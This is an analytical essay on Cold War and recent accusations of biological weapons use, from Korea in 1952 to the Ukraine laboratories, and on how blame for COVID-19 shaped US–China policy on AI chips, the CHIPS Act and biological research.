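In 1998 the Japanese newspaper Sankei Shimbun published extracts from 12 Soviet documents copied by hand in the Russian presidential archive. The historian Kathryn Weathersby translated them. Her paper *Deceiving the Deceivers* shows that the Soviet ambassador to North Korea wrote in April 1953 that Soviet advisers had helped the North Koreans create false plague areas for a visiting commission. In May the Soviet leadership told Mao Zedong that the accusations were "fictitious" and recommended that China drop them. Mao replied that the campaign had begun with reports from his commanders in the field.

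Wu Zhili, who ran the Chinese army's health service in Korea, called the whole affair a "false alarm" in a memoir published after his death. His laboratory had found no dangerous bacteria on the insects that soldiers collected, and his staff had found nobody who had suddenly fallen ill. When he reported this, his commander accused him of working for the Americans. Wu kept his job and later helped prepare evidence for the foreign visitors, and one of his assistants made a five-day trip to fetch plague cultures.

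Weathersby thinks the first reports were sincere. Soviet advisers had warned Chinese officers to expect germ attacks, and the officers mistook ordinary epidemics for them. In her account, Mao continued the campaign of accusations after learning that the reports were wrong, because it was useful at home and abroad. Leitenberg thinks any sincere alarm could have lasted only about a week, and that Chinese or Soviet officials may have planned the campaign earlier.

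The historians Stephen Endicott and Edward Hagerman still dispute that the charge was false. In *Twelve Newly Released Soviet-era 'Documents'* (1998), they point out that Lavrenti Beria, the Soviet security chief, collected much of the testimony to ruin a rival in the struggle to succeed Stalin. They argue that two faked sites would not prove that every site was fake, and say that Chinese archives list plague in 13 places in February and March 1952.

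Weathersby accepts that Soviet security officials often obtained false testimony, but notes that the whole leadership acted on it, even though doing so insulted its most important ally. Russian archives have since published Mao's original telegram to Stalin in full, and further records confirm that Soviet leaders discussed the matter in April 1953. Plague was already endemic in Manchuria, so outbreaks there are weak evidence of an attack.

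Other defenders of the charge rely on newer material. CounterPunch (2021) cites 28 intercepted communications that the CIA has released. These may show that Communist units believed they were under attack, but the units would have sent the same messages during a false alarm. *On the Biological Warfare “Hoax” Thesis* suggests that covert CIA operatives carried out the attacks. The United States lacked suitable weapons, which is stronger evidence against hundreds of germ-warfare flights than against a small secret test, but nobody has produced a record of such a test. The charge as China made it was almost certainly false.

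#### What the accusation changed

China and North Korea refused to admit inspectors from the Red Cross or WHO, and China said the inspectors would gather military intelligence for the Americans. Zhou threatened to treat captured airmen as war criminals. Crane, in *Korean War Biological Warfare Allegations Against The United States*, finds that the campaign had its greatest effect on the Chinese and North Korean home fronts. Soldiers and civilians fought harder and supported public-health work, although fear of germs made some troops panic.

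In June 1952, the United States proposed in the Security Council that the Red Cross investigate the charges of biological attack. The proposal was a publicity move as well as a request for an inquiry, because American officials expected a Soviet veto and had a second resolution ready, which concluded from the refusal that the charges must be false. The Soviet Union vetoed both resolutions.

The accusation also alarmed American officials. The US Air Force secretary warned that it might be preparation for a surprise biological attack, and American commanders in the Far East asked for biological and chemical munitions so that they could retaliate. But the United States had very few to send, and it did not change its policy of using such weapons only in retaliation until 1956. Neither Crane nor Leitenberg shows that the accusation caused that change.

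The charge that the United States had used biological weapons in the Korean War faded when the accusers wanted better relations. Soviet leaders retreated from it and decided to end the war within weeks of Stalin's death in March 1953, and the two sides signed an armistice that July. The retreat was less complete than Weathersby suggests, since Soviet diplomats repeated the charge that October. In 1969, during disarmament talks with Washington, a Soviet scientist joined foreign experts in declaring that there was no clear evidence that anyone had used biological agents as modern weapons.

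Chinese officials did not withdraw the accusation, but at least one thought it was no longer useful. In about 1986 Huang Kecheng, a former army chief of staff, asked Wu to tell military historians that the Americans had not used germ weapons in Korea. Huang said it was inappropriate to keep raising the subject because relations with the United States were "not bad". Wu lost his nerve and told the historians only that there was not enough evidence. In 2008 a Chinese military historian made a weaker claim than China's earlier one, writing that one could not deny American use.

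### The Sverdlovsk anthrax leak

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In March 1980 the US government publicly asked whether the anthrax had escaped from a military laboratory in the city. If so, the Soviet Union was probably violating the Biological Weapons Convention, which it had helped to draft.

American analysts believed this but could publish little evidence, and some allies and independent American experts thought their case was thin. In 1988 a Soviet official, Pyotr Burgasov, brought autopsy records and photographs to the United States. This material persuaded many Western scientists that the meat explanation was right, even though the autopsies included signs of inhaled anthrax, according to The National Interest's *Anthrax Killed Dozens in Russia in 1979 (Thanks to a Secret Bioweapon)*.

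The Americans were right. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president and formerly the chief Communist official in the region, acknowledged that military researchers trying to make a germ weapon had caused the outbreak (Los Angeles Times, 1992). The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who had found the Soviet explanation plausible, then went to the city with colleagues to investigate. In *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), they reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the laboratory. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak.

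It had therefore taken 12 years, and the collapse of the Soviet Union, to confirm a true accusation that the Soviet government had denied. During that time the United States asked for explanations and remained in the treaty. It did not complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1986 the treaty's members agreed to exchange information about high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks, partly because Sverdlovsk had raised doubts. The Soviet military meanwhile built up anthrax production at another site, in Kazakhstan.

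The timing makes it hard to blame the accusation for the collapse of US–Soviet relations. In June 1979, two months after the Sverdlovsk leak, the two countries signed a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December. In January 1980 President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty and restricted sales of grain and advanced technology to the Soviet Union. The US government raised the leak publicly in March.

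### Yellow rain

In a speech in Berlin on 13 September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union of supplying fungal poisons to its allies in Southeast Asia (Tucker, 2001, *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*). Refugees from Laos and Cambodia had described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that made people ill or killed them. Many were Hmong, who had fought alongside the Americans in Laos. The US government also relied on laboratory tests that found the poisons in a few samples, and on intelligence it kept secret.

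In 1983, Meselson and several other scientists proposed instead that the yellow spots on leaves and rocks were honeybee feces. The spots consisted largely of pollen, and the grains were hollow, as they are after a bee has digested them. Wild Asian honeybees leave their nests in large groups to defecate, often too high for people on the ground to notice. Members of Meselson's team were caught in such a shower in Thailand in 1984. Chinese scientists had reached the same conclusion after yellow drops fell on Jiangsu province in 1976.

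American and British military laboratories tested many more samples and generally could not reproduce the early findings. The bee explanation accounts for the spots better than for the refugees' illnesses, which might have been caused by disease, conventional weapons or riot-control agents. A few researchers still think some kind of chemical attack took place, and the US government never withdrew the charge. But the claim about fungal poisons is probably false, and Meselson was probably right to doubt it, though he had been wrong to doubt the American account of Sverdlovsk.

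The Reagan administration published two reports on yellow rain and pressed the UN to investigate. UN experts could not enter Laos or Cambodia and reached no firm conclusion. In December 1982 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate future allegations, a step towards the mechanism it set out in 1987. The accusation also gave officials an argument for resuming chemical weapons production, which the United States had stopped in 1969. Production resumed in 1987, but the army had already wanted this before Haig's speech.

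The accusation had little effect on other dealings between the superpowers. Talks on medium-range nuclear missiles opened 11 weeks after the speech, and in 1983 the United States signed a five-year agreement to sell the Soviet Union grain. President Reagan did restrict technology exports in December 1981, but in response to martial law in Poland.

### AIDS and the US Army

On 17 July 1983 the Patriot, an Indian newspaper, published an anonymous letter claiming that AIDS was a biological weapon made at the US Army's Fort Detrick, according to the history website Bunk. The letter drew little attention. In 1985 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, revived the story, and that September it told its Bulgarian counterpart about the campaign (see East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023)). A Soviet weekly printed the claim in October.

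According to History News Network's *Lessons From Operation 'Denver,' the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign*, the KGB and its East German partner, the Stasi, knowingly spread the false story using forged documents and false testimony from supposed experts, and had more success than they expected. Kathleen Bailey, a US State Department official, wrote that the story had appeared in major newspapers in more than 50 countries (Bailey (1987), in *Soviets Sponsor Spread of AIDS Disinformation*). She also complained that it distracted people from fighting the disease.

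Soviet doctors had begun to find AIDS at home and wanted help from American researchers, who were ahead of them. In 1987 American health officials told Moscow they would not cooperate on AIDS research while the campaign continued. Secretary of State George Shultz complained about the campaign to Mikhail Gorbachev that October. Gorbachev was angry, but a week later two prominent Soviet scientists disowned the story in the newspaper Izvestia, and Soviet media mostly stopped repeating it. The East Germans kept spreading it longer.

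This is the clearest case of scientific cooperation helping to end an accusation. The pressure worked because the Soviet government wanted American scientific cooperation and better relations generally. Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty banning medium-range missiles in December. The KGB also did not believe its own accusation, which would make it easier to withdraw than if the Soviet government had thought the United States really had caused an epidemic.

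In 1992 the head of Russian foreign intelligence acknowledged the KGB's role in spreading the story about HIV, but some people continued to believe it after the Soviet Union collapsed. In a 2005 survey of African Americans, about a quarter of respondents agreed that the virus had come from a government laboratory.

### Laboratories in Ukraine

In March 2022, days after invading Ukraine, Russia said it had captured evidence of American-funded biological weapons work there. The United States had paid about $200 million since 2005 to improve 46 Ukrainian laboratories and health sites, under a programme that grew out of efforts to secure dangerous material left over from the Soviet Union. Russian officials also cited orders to destroy samples when the war began, but WHO had advised Ukraine to destroy dangerous pathogens so that the fighting would not release them. The UN's disarmament chief said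 the UN knew of no biological weapons programme in Ukraine.

China sided with Russia, and its foreign ministry asked Washington to disclose what the laboratories did. Crane, writing that month, compared the claims to those of 1952 and predicted falsified evidence and demands for an investigation. Russia did demand an investigation. It first called a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention's members, which ended without agreement, and then complained to the Security Council.

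On 2 November 2022, only Russia and China voted for Russia's proposed inquiry in the UN Security Council. The United States, Britain and France voted against it, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so this one would have failed even without a veto. Russia wanted a commission made up of the Council's own members instead of independent experts, which gave skeptical governments another reason not to support it.

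Russia has continued to make the accusation, with no visible effect on a relationship that the war had already wrecked. That December, members of the treaty, including Russia and the United States, even agreed to set up a working group on strengthening it.

### Whether blame drove the rivalry

According to an overview by East Carolina University, the American charge about Sverdlovsk is true and the yellow rain charge is unproven and probably false. The table covers the other three cases and what happened to each rivalry.

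| Accusation | Was it true? | Relations at the time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germ warfare in Korea, 1952 | Almost certainly not | Open war | Moscow retreated from it in 1953 as it sought an end to the war |
| Sverdlovsk leak, 1980 | Yes | Broken by Afghanistan | Both stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet programme grew |
| Yellow rain, 1981 | Probably not | Already hostile | Nuclear talks and grain sales went ahead |
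| AIDS, 1983–87 | No | Hostile, then improving | Moscow backed down in 1987 |
| Ukraine laboratories, 2022 | No good evidence | War in Ukraine | The Council rejected an inquiry |

In these cases, blame mostly depended on the state of the rivalry. The accusers were at war, or relations had already broken down for other reasons, and two of the false charges faded once Moscow wanted something from Washington. Whether a charge was true made little difference. The accurate American claim about Sverdlovsk changed Soviet behaviour no more than the doubtful one about yellow rain.

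Cold War export controls are the closest parallel to the present dispute over AI chips. Washington could have restricted technology exports to punish the Soviet Union for Sverdlovsk or yellow rain, but it tightened controls in response to the invasion of Afghanistan and martial law in Poland instead. This suggests that blame for an outbreak would be more likely to strengthen the case for chip controls that American officials already wanted than to create demand for new ones. The parallel is imperfect because neither accusation involved American deaths. The Sverdlovsk leak killed Soviet citizens, and the reported victims of yellow rain were in Asia.

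Blame had some effects of its own, but none changed the general course of a rivalry. It led American commanders in 1952 to ask for weapons they might not otherwise have requested, and in the 1980s it gave supporters of chemical weapons another argument. It also contributed to two modest steps towards cooperation, the UN investigation mechanism and the data exchanges of 1986.

Five cases are too few to show how leaders would react to a pandemic. Korea was the only case in which large numbers of the accuser's own people were dying of the diseases it complained about, and the accuser was already fighting the country it blamed. AIDS was the only pandemic of the five, and the government that blamed a rival for it knew the charge was false. None of the cases involved a government at peace that sincerely blamed a rival for an epidemic killing its citizens on a large scale. Anger would be much greater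 in that situation, so these cases probably understate the effects blame could have.

### Suspicions that stayed private

The record also includes only accusations that governments made in public. A government that suspects a rival may say nothing because its evidence comes from a spy, because it wants an agreement on something else, or because it intends to respond in secret. In March 1952, while the United States was denying that it had used germ weapons, the CIA reported in a secret estimate that China might have set up a small biological weapons programme with Soviet supervisors and 120 Japanese specialists. Leitenberg found no further information about their activities.

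Suspicions raised in private have sometimes led to cooperation. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Soviet scientist, defected to Britain and revealed that his country had a huge biological weapons programme. Public accusations could have damaged Gorbachev and the arms talks then under way, so the American and British governments raised the matter with him privately in 1990. Soviet officials let American and British inspectors visit several sites in January 1991, though they concealed much of the work. That was more access than any public accusation against Moscow had produced.

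Ken Alibek, who helped to run the Soviet biological weapons programme before leaving for the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans secretly continued their own programme after President Nixon ended it in 1969. The American diplomat and historian Raymond Garthoff argued that US intelligence had encouraged this belief by feeding Soviet spies false reports. The belief was only one reason for the Soviet programme, which employed tens of thousands of people and became the largest ever built. But this private suspicion probably did more to drive the arms race than any of the five public accusations.

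Counting only public accusations therefore leaves out suspicions that governments set aside for the sake of an agreement and those they acted on in secret. No one can say which kind is more common. If Chinese or American officials privately concluded that the other side had caused an outbreak, they might respond with a classified AI project, and outsiders would have no reason to connect it with the disease.

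## What COVID-19 did to US–China relations and technology policy

COVID-19 is the closest case to the one missing from the Cold War record. The United States and China were at peace, and many American officials sincerely believed that China had caused or hidden a disease that eventually killed more than a million Americans. If blame hardens technology policy, the effect should be visible in what the two governments did from 2020 onwards.

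Blame for COVID-19 helped American officials who already wanted tougher measures against China overcome the resistance of a president who had been protecting a trade deal. It also led directly to limits on biological research with China. It had little to do with the controls on AI chips, which officials planned for other reasons.

### The accusations

The dispute began with each government complaining about the other's behaviour. American officials said Beijing had ignored repeated offers to send experts in early 2020. Chinese officials said Washington had spread panic by barring most travellers from China instead of helping.

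Rumours that someone had made the virus were already circulating in both countries. Bandeira, Aleksejeva and colleagues traced them in *Weaponized* (2021) through 311 articles and posts from at least 26 countries. Users of the Chinese social network Weibo were speculating about an American virus on 31 December 2019, the day WHO's office in China learned of the outbreak. On 5 January a Hong Kong-based Twitter account hinted that China had created it. By the end of the month Senator Tom Cotton had pointed out that Wuhan had China's only top-security laboratory, though he later said that an accident and an engineered virus were separate possibilities.

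At first the Chinese government did not encourage these theories. China's ambassador in Washington, Cui Tiankai, called the idea of a man-made virus "absolutely crazy" in February, and state newspapers published articles debunking it. The official position began to change on 27 February, when Zhong Nanshan, a doctor prominent in China's response, said without giving evidence that the disease might not have originated in China. Zhang Wenhong, a leading specialist in Shanghai, disagreed with him in the state-run China Daily the next day.

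Bandeira and colleagues' timeline shows how Chinese officials came to cite a story that Chinese newspapers had helped to create. On 21 February a Japanese broadcaster misread a statement by US health officials and suggested that some US flu deaths might have been COVID-19. Two Communist Party newspapers repeated this as a sign that the virus had been in the United States in 2019. A writer for a Canadian conspiracy website then cited these reports. In mid-March Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman, shared the website's material on Twitter and suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan. Soldiers from many countries had competed there in the Military World Games in October 2019. Zhao also pointed to the army's laboratories at Fort Detrick, where regulators had halted work on dangerous pathogens in 2019 because of safety failures.

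Trump had been calling the coronavirus a "foreign virus". Days after Zhao's posts he began to call it the "Chinese virus", and said he was answering the false claim about American soldiers. Chinese officials called the phrase racist. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo preferred "Wuhan virus", and on 25 March the G7 foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint statement because he insisted on the term.

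The row eased for a few weeks after Trump and Xi spoke by phone in late March, then worsened. Trump said on 30 April that he had seen evidence that the virus came from the Wuhan Institute of Virology, and Pompeo claimed on 3 May that there was "enormous evidence" for this. As the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. and China are sliding into a Cold War nobody needs* reported that week, the top US general and Anthony Fauci both said they had seen none. A Chinese state television newscaster called Pompeo an evil politician.

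Some Americans also wanted China to pay for the pandemic. In late April 2020 Trump said he might seek compensation, and in June 2021, after leaving office, he put the figure at $10 trillion. A Chinese spokesman asked whether anyone had made the United States pay for AIDS or the 2009 swine flu. Missouri sued the Chinese government in April 2020. Foreign governments are usually immune from such suits, so an appeals court let Missouri pursue only its claim that China had hoarded protective equipment. China did not appear in court, and in March 2025 a judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion by default. The city of Wuhan and its virology institute have since sued Missouri in a Chinese court for about $50 billion, and neither side is likely to collect.

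Most American officials accused China of concealing the outbreak or accidentally releasing the virus, although Trump sometimes speculated that the release had been intentional. Zhao did not specify whether he was alleging an accident or an attack. Neither government claimed to be responding to an act of war, which probably limited the damage to relations.

The accusations outlasted Trump's first term. He announced in July 2020 that the United States would leave WHO, which he accused of siding with China, and told the UN General Assembly in September that it should hold China accountable. President Biden ordered a new intelligence review of the virus's origin in May 2021. That summer Beijing wrote to WHO that anyone who still suspected the Wuhan institute should also investigate Fort Detrick and the University of North Carolina, which had a coronavirus laboratory. It enclosed a petition that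 it said 25 million Chinese internet users had signed.

### What was already under way

American policy towards China had been hardening for more than two years when the virus appeared. The 2017 National Security Strategy called China a "revisionist power", and tariffs followed in 2018. That year, Congress told the Commerce Department to identify emerging technologies that needed export controls, and the department asked for comments on a list that included AI and biotechnology. The Justice Department also began a campaign against Chinese espionage. *COVID-19 and the Reification of the US-China "Cold War"* calls this a "steady crescendo", and argues that security and economic hawks took control of China policy once moderates such as the economic adviser Gary Cohn had left.

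In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei, China's largest maker of telecoms equipment, on the Entity List, which stops American companies from selling to a listed firm without a licence. That October it added 28 Chinese organisations, including the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek, for their part in the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. The American case against Chinese AI was therefore initially about repression and security, and it began three months before anyone outside China had heard of the virus.

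Officials' language had also changed. *Countering China* dates the shift to 2019, when Washington went from accusing the Communist Party mainly of unfairness to accusing it of malevolence. That October, Pompeo said Americans were finally realising how hostile the party was to them.

Ryan Hass, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who had worked in the Obama White House, argued in *Lessons from the Trump Administration's Policy Experiment on China* (2020) that the trend towards competition began before Trump and Xi and would probably outlast both. He considered Beijing's behaviour the main reason relations had worsened.

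These measures show that blame did not start the technology contest. They leave open whether blame made it harsher or faster.

### What changed in 2020

The best reason to think blame made policy harsher is that Trump had been holding his officials back. According to Axios' *Trump's U.S.-China transformation* (2021), his wish for a trade deal kept the administration from sanctioning Chinese officials in 2019 whom it held responsible for human rights abuses. In January 2020 he got the deal, in which China promised to buy an additional $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. At the signing he called it a "momentous step" and thanked Xi (Trump, 2020, *Remarks With Vice Premier Liu He of China*).

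By May, Trump was no longer pleased with the trade deal. On 8 May he said he was "having a very hard time with China" because the pandemic "sort of overrides so much" (Bloomberg News, *Trump casts doubt on future of China trade deal after phone call*, 2020). The following week he said that the ink was barely dry when "the plague came over", and that the deal did not feel the same (Dawn, *Pandemic clouds US-China trade deal*). In July he said that relations were "severely damaged" and that he was not thinking about a second deal (The Hill, *Trump indicates phase two deal with China unlikely*).

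Officials who wanted to confront China then found Trump easier to persuade. ThePrint's *It's clear Trump's hardliners are in charge of US policy on China*, a July 2020 Bloomberg report, described a small group, led by Pompeo and deputy national security adviser Matt Pottinger, that met little resistance from the White House. Mira Rapp-Hooper, who later worked on Asia policy for Biden, told Bloomberg that the administration had pursued "a very narrow China policy" until that spring.

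#### The Huawei chip rule

The most useful test of whether blame for the pandemic affected technology policy is a rule that officials had drafted before the pandemic reached the United States. Huawei had kept buying advanced chips after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in 2019, because chipmakers in Taiwan and elsewhere could still make them with American equipment. By February 2020 the department was working on a rule to stop this. That month Trump publicly objected to restricting sales to China and complained that people always used national security as an excuse. Senior officials agreed on the rule in late March, and the department issued it on 15 May.

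The proposal was much the same before and after the outbreak, but the president's attitude had changed. His anger about the virus is a plausible reason, but officials could also show that the 2019 listing was not working, and senators from both parties were pressing for action. Blame probably brought the rule forward, but a version of it might well have come anyway.

The other main steps of 2020 differ in how much they owed to blame.

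| Step in 2020 | What came before it | Reason officials gave | Likely part played by blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei chip rule, May | Huawei's listing in 2019 and a draft rule | Huawei was getting round the listing | Probably removed the president's objections |
| More Chinese AI and surveillance firms listed, May | The October 2019 listings | Xinjiang and military ties | Little |
| Strategy paper on China, May | The 2017 strategy | Congress had asked for it | Little, except perhaps in tone |
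| Sanctions over Hong Kong and Xinjiang, July and August | Trump had held similar sanctions back | Repression | Indirect, because he no longer valued the trade deal as much |
| Closure of China's Houston consulate, July | The 2018 campaign against espionage | Spying and theft of research | Some |
| Notice of leaving WHO, July | Nothing comparable | WHO's handling of the pandemic and deference to China | Decisive |

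The strategy paper described the policy of competition the administration had adopted in 2017 and the administration's acceptance that relations would be more strained as a result. China closed the American consulate in Chengdu in response to the closure of its own consulate in Houston.

#### Other explanations

Other things besides blame also changed in 2020. Beijing imposed a national security law on Hong Kong in June, which would have brought sanctions in any year, and the US presidential election was approaching. John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, claimed that Trump judged China policy by its effect on his chances of re-election. If so, the trade deal may have lost its appeal mainly because the economic collapse had made it useless as a campaign theme. Max Baucus, a former American ambassador to Beijing, called the hard line "partly electioneering". On this view, Trump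 blamed China because he had already decided to campaign against it.

Trump also sounded less angry than his advisers. In early May he said that China had made a mistake and tried to cover it up, while Pompeo was denouncing 40 years of appeasement. Trump never cancelled the trade deal, and when his trade adviser Peter Navarro seemed to suggest in June that it was over, he wrote that it was "fully intact" (Fortune, *Trump says China trade deal is 'fully intact'*, 2020). *U.S.'s China Hawks Drive Hard-Line Policies After Trump Turns on Beijing* (Davis, O'Keeffe and Wei, 2020) reported that the trade representative, Robert Lighthizer, worked with the Treasury secretary to preserve the deal but had little influence on security matters. Trump had not approved a proposal to ban Communist Party members from the country, and ideas for undermining Hong Kong's currency and negotiating free trade with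 Taiwan were not adopted.

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026) gives the pandemic more weight. According to its history of Biden's China policy, optimism about relations had been growing early in 2020, and the outbreak ended any hope of a détente. This account may give the trade deal too much credit, since the deal left most of the tariffs and all the disputes over technology in place.

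In 2002–03 China spent months hiding an outbreak of SARS, a disease caused by a coronavirus related to the COVID-19 virus, and the US government did not use this against it. The two countries then expanded their cooperation on public health, including American help for China's disease-control system. They were trying to draw closer at the time, so the state of the relationship seems to have mattered most to the US response, as it did in the Cold War cases. But SARS killed nobody in the United States, so the US government had much less to forgive than it did after COVID-19.

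### How Chinese policy changed

Chinese leaders wanted to depend less on foreign technology long before 2020. The "Made in China 2025" industrial plan dates from 2015, and the national plan to lead the world in AI dates from 2017. In May 2020 they adopted "dual circulation", a policy of relying more on domestic demand and supply while still trading abroad. Wang (2024), in *COVID-19 and U.S.-China Relations*, presents this as part of a decoupling that began with the trade war and sped up because of the pandemic.

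American accusations about the virus are a weak explanation for that policy. Chinese leaders announced it the day before the new Huawei rule. By then the United States had been cutting off Chinese companies for a year, and lockdowns had interrupted world trade for several months. Either problem would have given Chinese leaders reason to want their own suppliers. There is no public evidence that Beijing sped up its AI programme because it blamed the United States for the outbreak, and it is unclear whether senior leaders believed Zhao's claim.

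China's early success in containing the virus probably influenced its leaders more than the argument over the virus's origin did. By late 2020 Xi was reportedly telling officials that "the East is rising and the West is declining". A government that expects its rival to decline has less reason to make concessions, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace says China's confidence made relations worse, although it acknowledges that it had no access to Chinese internal records.

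Blame affected how Beijing treated its accusers. In February 2020 it expelled three Wall Street Journal reporters over the headline of an opinion article that called China "the real sick man of Asia", and in March it expelled reporters from three American newspapers after Washington limited the staff of Chinese state media. In April Australia became the first country to call publicly for an independent inquiry into the pandemic. China put heavy duties on Australian barley the next month and later restricted wine, coal and other goods. The barley case had begun in 2018 as an ordinary trade complaint, so the timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation. But in November Chinese diplomats gave Australian journalists a list of 14 grievances that included the call for an inquiry.

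The pandemic also led China to treat biology as a security matter. Xi called for this in February 2020, and that October China passed a biosecurity law covering laboratories, pathogens and genetic data. Chinese scientists had to get official approval before publishing on the virus's origin. These measures protected the government against future outbreaks and embarrassment over COVID-19, and made it harder for foreigners to learn what had happened.

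### Why the United States restricted AI chips

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration introduced the controls that still shape the AI rivalry. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. BIS said that China was rapidly building supercomputers with military uses, and that the rule was meant to limit China's ability to buy or make the high-end chips involved (Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022)). BIS also cited the use of such technology in human rights abuses, but it did not cite the origin of COVID-19.

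Official reasons can leave things out, but the Carnegie Endowment interviewed 33 former Biden officials and reconstructed the private debate behind the decision. Researchers at Georgetown University had been developing proposals to restrict chips and chipmaking tools since Trump's first term, and several of them joined Biden's National Security Council (NSC). They believed that AI would improve steadily with computing power and, like supporters of the dominance doctrine, that an early lead would last, so they thought a small early restriction would do more than a large later one. The NSC's senior members approved a strategy based on this thinking in the summer of 2021.

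A first plan was ready by the end of that year, but officials argued over it for months. The Treasury thought China would catch up anyway and wanted to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. It warned that cutting them off would push them to build their own chip industry. Nvidia and other chipmakers lobbied against the plan. Biden sided with the NSC, which had concluded that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and the United States should make its lead as large as possible.

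An unrelated crisis decided the timing. In August 2022 China held large military exercises after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. One official told Carnegie that China's reaction "enabled us to pull the trigger". The pandemic did not have this effect, but the episode shows how an accusation over an outbreak might. Officials who have a finished plan but face powerful opponents can use a rival's bad behaviour to end the argument, even if the behaviour has nothing to do with the plan.

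The pandemic did influence officials' thinking in another way, by adding to the fear of falling behind that drives a race. Biden's team took office believing that China was gaining quickly while the United States was still struggling to recover. In one widely cited forecast, China's economy would become the larger of the two by 2028. The team also thought Chinese leaders were convinced that America was in terminal decline, and concluded that the 2020s would be the "decisive decade". Their fear would have been much the same if everyone had agreed that the virus had a natural origin.

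Former officials may prefer to remember a decision as strategic rather than made in anger, and Carnegie acknowledges that they may flatter themselves. But their accounts agree on the order of events, and the main proposals date from before the pandemic.

US officials later added biological weapons to their reasons for export controls. In October 2023 BIS tightened the rules to limit China's use of large AI systems and its development of weapons of mass destruction. In January 2025 it issued a wider rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world, arguing that advanced AI could help people without expert training develop such weapons. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in May. BIS also restricted sales to China of certain laboratory instruments in January 2025 because they produce the kind of data that developers use to train biological AI models. Officials issued both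 January 2025 rules out of concern about future weapons, not to seek redress for COVID-19.

### The chip shortage and the CHIPS Act

COVID-19 helped pass the most expensive American technology law of the period by contributing to a chip shortage, rather than through blame for the pandemic. When the pandemic began, carmakers expected sales to collapse and cancelled their chip orders. Chip factories switched to making chips for laptops and other electronics for people working at home. Demand for cars then recovered faster than expected, and new chip capacity takes years to build. A winter storm in Texas and a factory fire in Japan worsened the shortage in early 2021. Car plants stood idle, prices rose, and the Commerce Department estimated that the shortage cost the American economy about $240 billion that year.

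Proposals to subsidise chip factories predated the shortage. Senators introduced a bill in June 2020, when the main argument was the risk of relying on Taiwan, and Congress authorised a programme at the end of that year without funding it. The shortage gave members of Congress an example that voters could see at car dealerships.

The CHIPS and Science Act became law in August 2022, with $52.7 billion for semiconductors. Companies that take the money may not expand advanced chip production in China for ten years. The Carnegie Endowment found that presenting the bill as a response to China won over some Republicans, although the same argument did little for the rest of Biden's economic programme. Tom Cotton opposed the bill because he wanted the effort to go into military spending.

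If the virus had first appeared in Brazil, the cancelled orders and idle car plants would have been the same. The law therefore did not depend on blame for the outbreak, though blame added to the general hostility to China that made the law easier to pass. Any severe future pandemic could also disrupt chip supplies and make governments want their own, whether or not anyone accuses a rival.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was still worried about supply when it imposed the October controls. It phased in the rule and added a temporary licence so that some manufacturing in China for customers elsewhere could continue (BIS, 2022).

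### Biological research and biotechnology

The influence of blame is much easier to find in biology. On 17 April 2020 a reporter asked Trump about an American grant to EcoHealth Alliance that had supported work at the Wuhan institute, and he said he would end it. The National Institutes of Health cancelled the grant a week later. In December 2022 Congress barred the health department from funding research on potential pandemic pathogens in countries that officials consider a security concern. In 2023 the department suspended the Wuhan institute from federal funding because the institute had not supplied documents about its safety, then excluded it for ten years.

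In May 2025 Trump went further and signed an order directing agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research, which could make a pathogen more harmful or more contagious, in China and other countries of concern, and in any country without adequate oversight. The order also paused such work in the United States until officials wrote a new policy, and it called for stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA. The White House's summary gave the bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan institute as an example of what the order was meant to prevent.

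These controls are unilateral, so the research can continue with Chinese funding. An institute that takes American money has to answer American questions about safety, even if it answers them badly, and Washington loses that influence when the money stops. The controls do prevent American taxpayers from supporting another disputed experiment, but it is doubtful that they make an accident in China less likely.

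#### The BIOSECURE Act

The BIOSECURE Act, which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill, is a less clear case. It stops federal agencies from buying equipment or services from "biotechnology companies of concern", and from doing business with contractors that use them for government work. Early drafts named five companies, including the gene-sequencing company BGI and the drug manufacturer WuXi AppTec. The final version left it to the White House budget office to draw up the list.

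Its supporters said that Chinese companies could pass Americans' genetic data to the Chinese military and that the United States relied on them too much for medicines. The pandemic added to both worries. BGI offered to help several American states set up COVID-19 testing laboratories in 2020, and US intelligence officials warned the states that the company might collect patients' data. Shortages of masks and drugs made dependence on China look dangerous. Neither worry depends on who caused the outbreak, but members of Congress who already blamed China had little reason to trust its biotechnology companies.

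The law could affect AI, because gene-sequencing companies hold much of the data needed to train biological models. But its backers wrote it mainly to protect data and supply chains, not to slow Chinese AI.

#### Lost contacts

American and Chinese health officials had lost some of their contact before the outbreak. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had about 47 people in China when Trump took office in 2017 and about 14 when the pandemic began. In Wang's book, the public-health specialists Joan Kaufman and Michael Gallo blame geopolitical tension for the cuts and say the cuts hindered cooperation and data-sharing once the virus appeared. The rivalry had already left the United States with fewer people who could have found out what was happening in Wuhan, and the lack of information then made it easier for both sides to make accusations.

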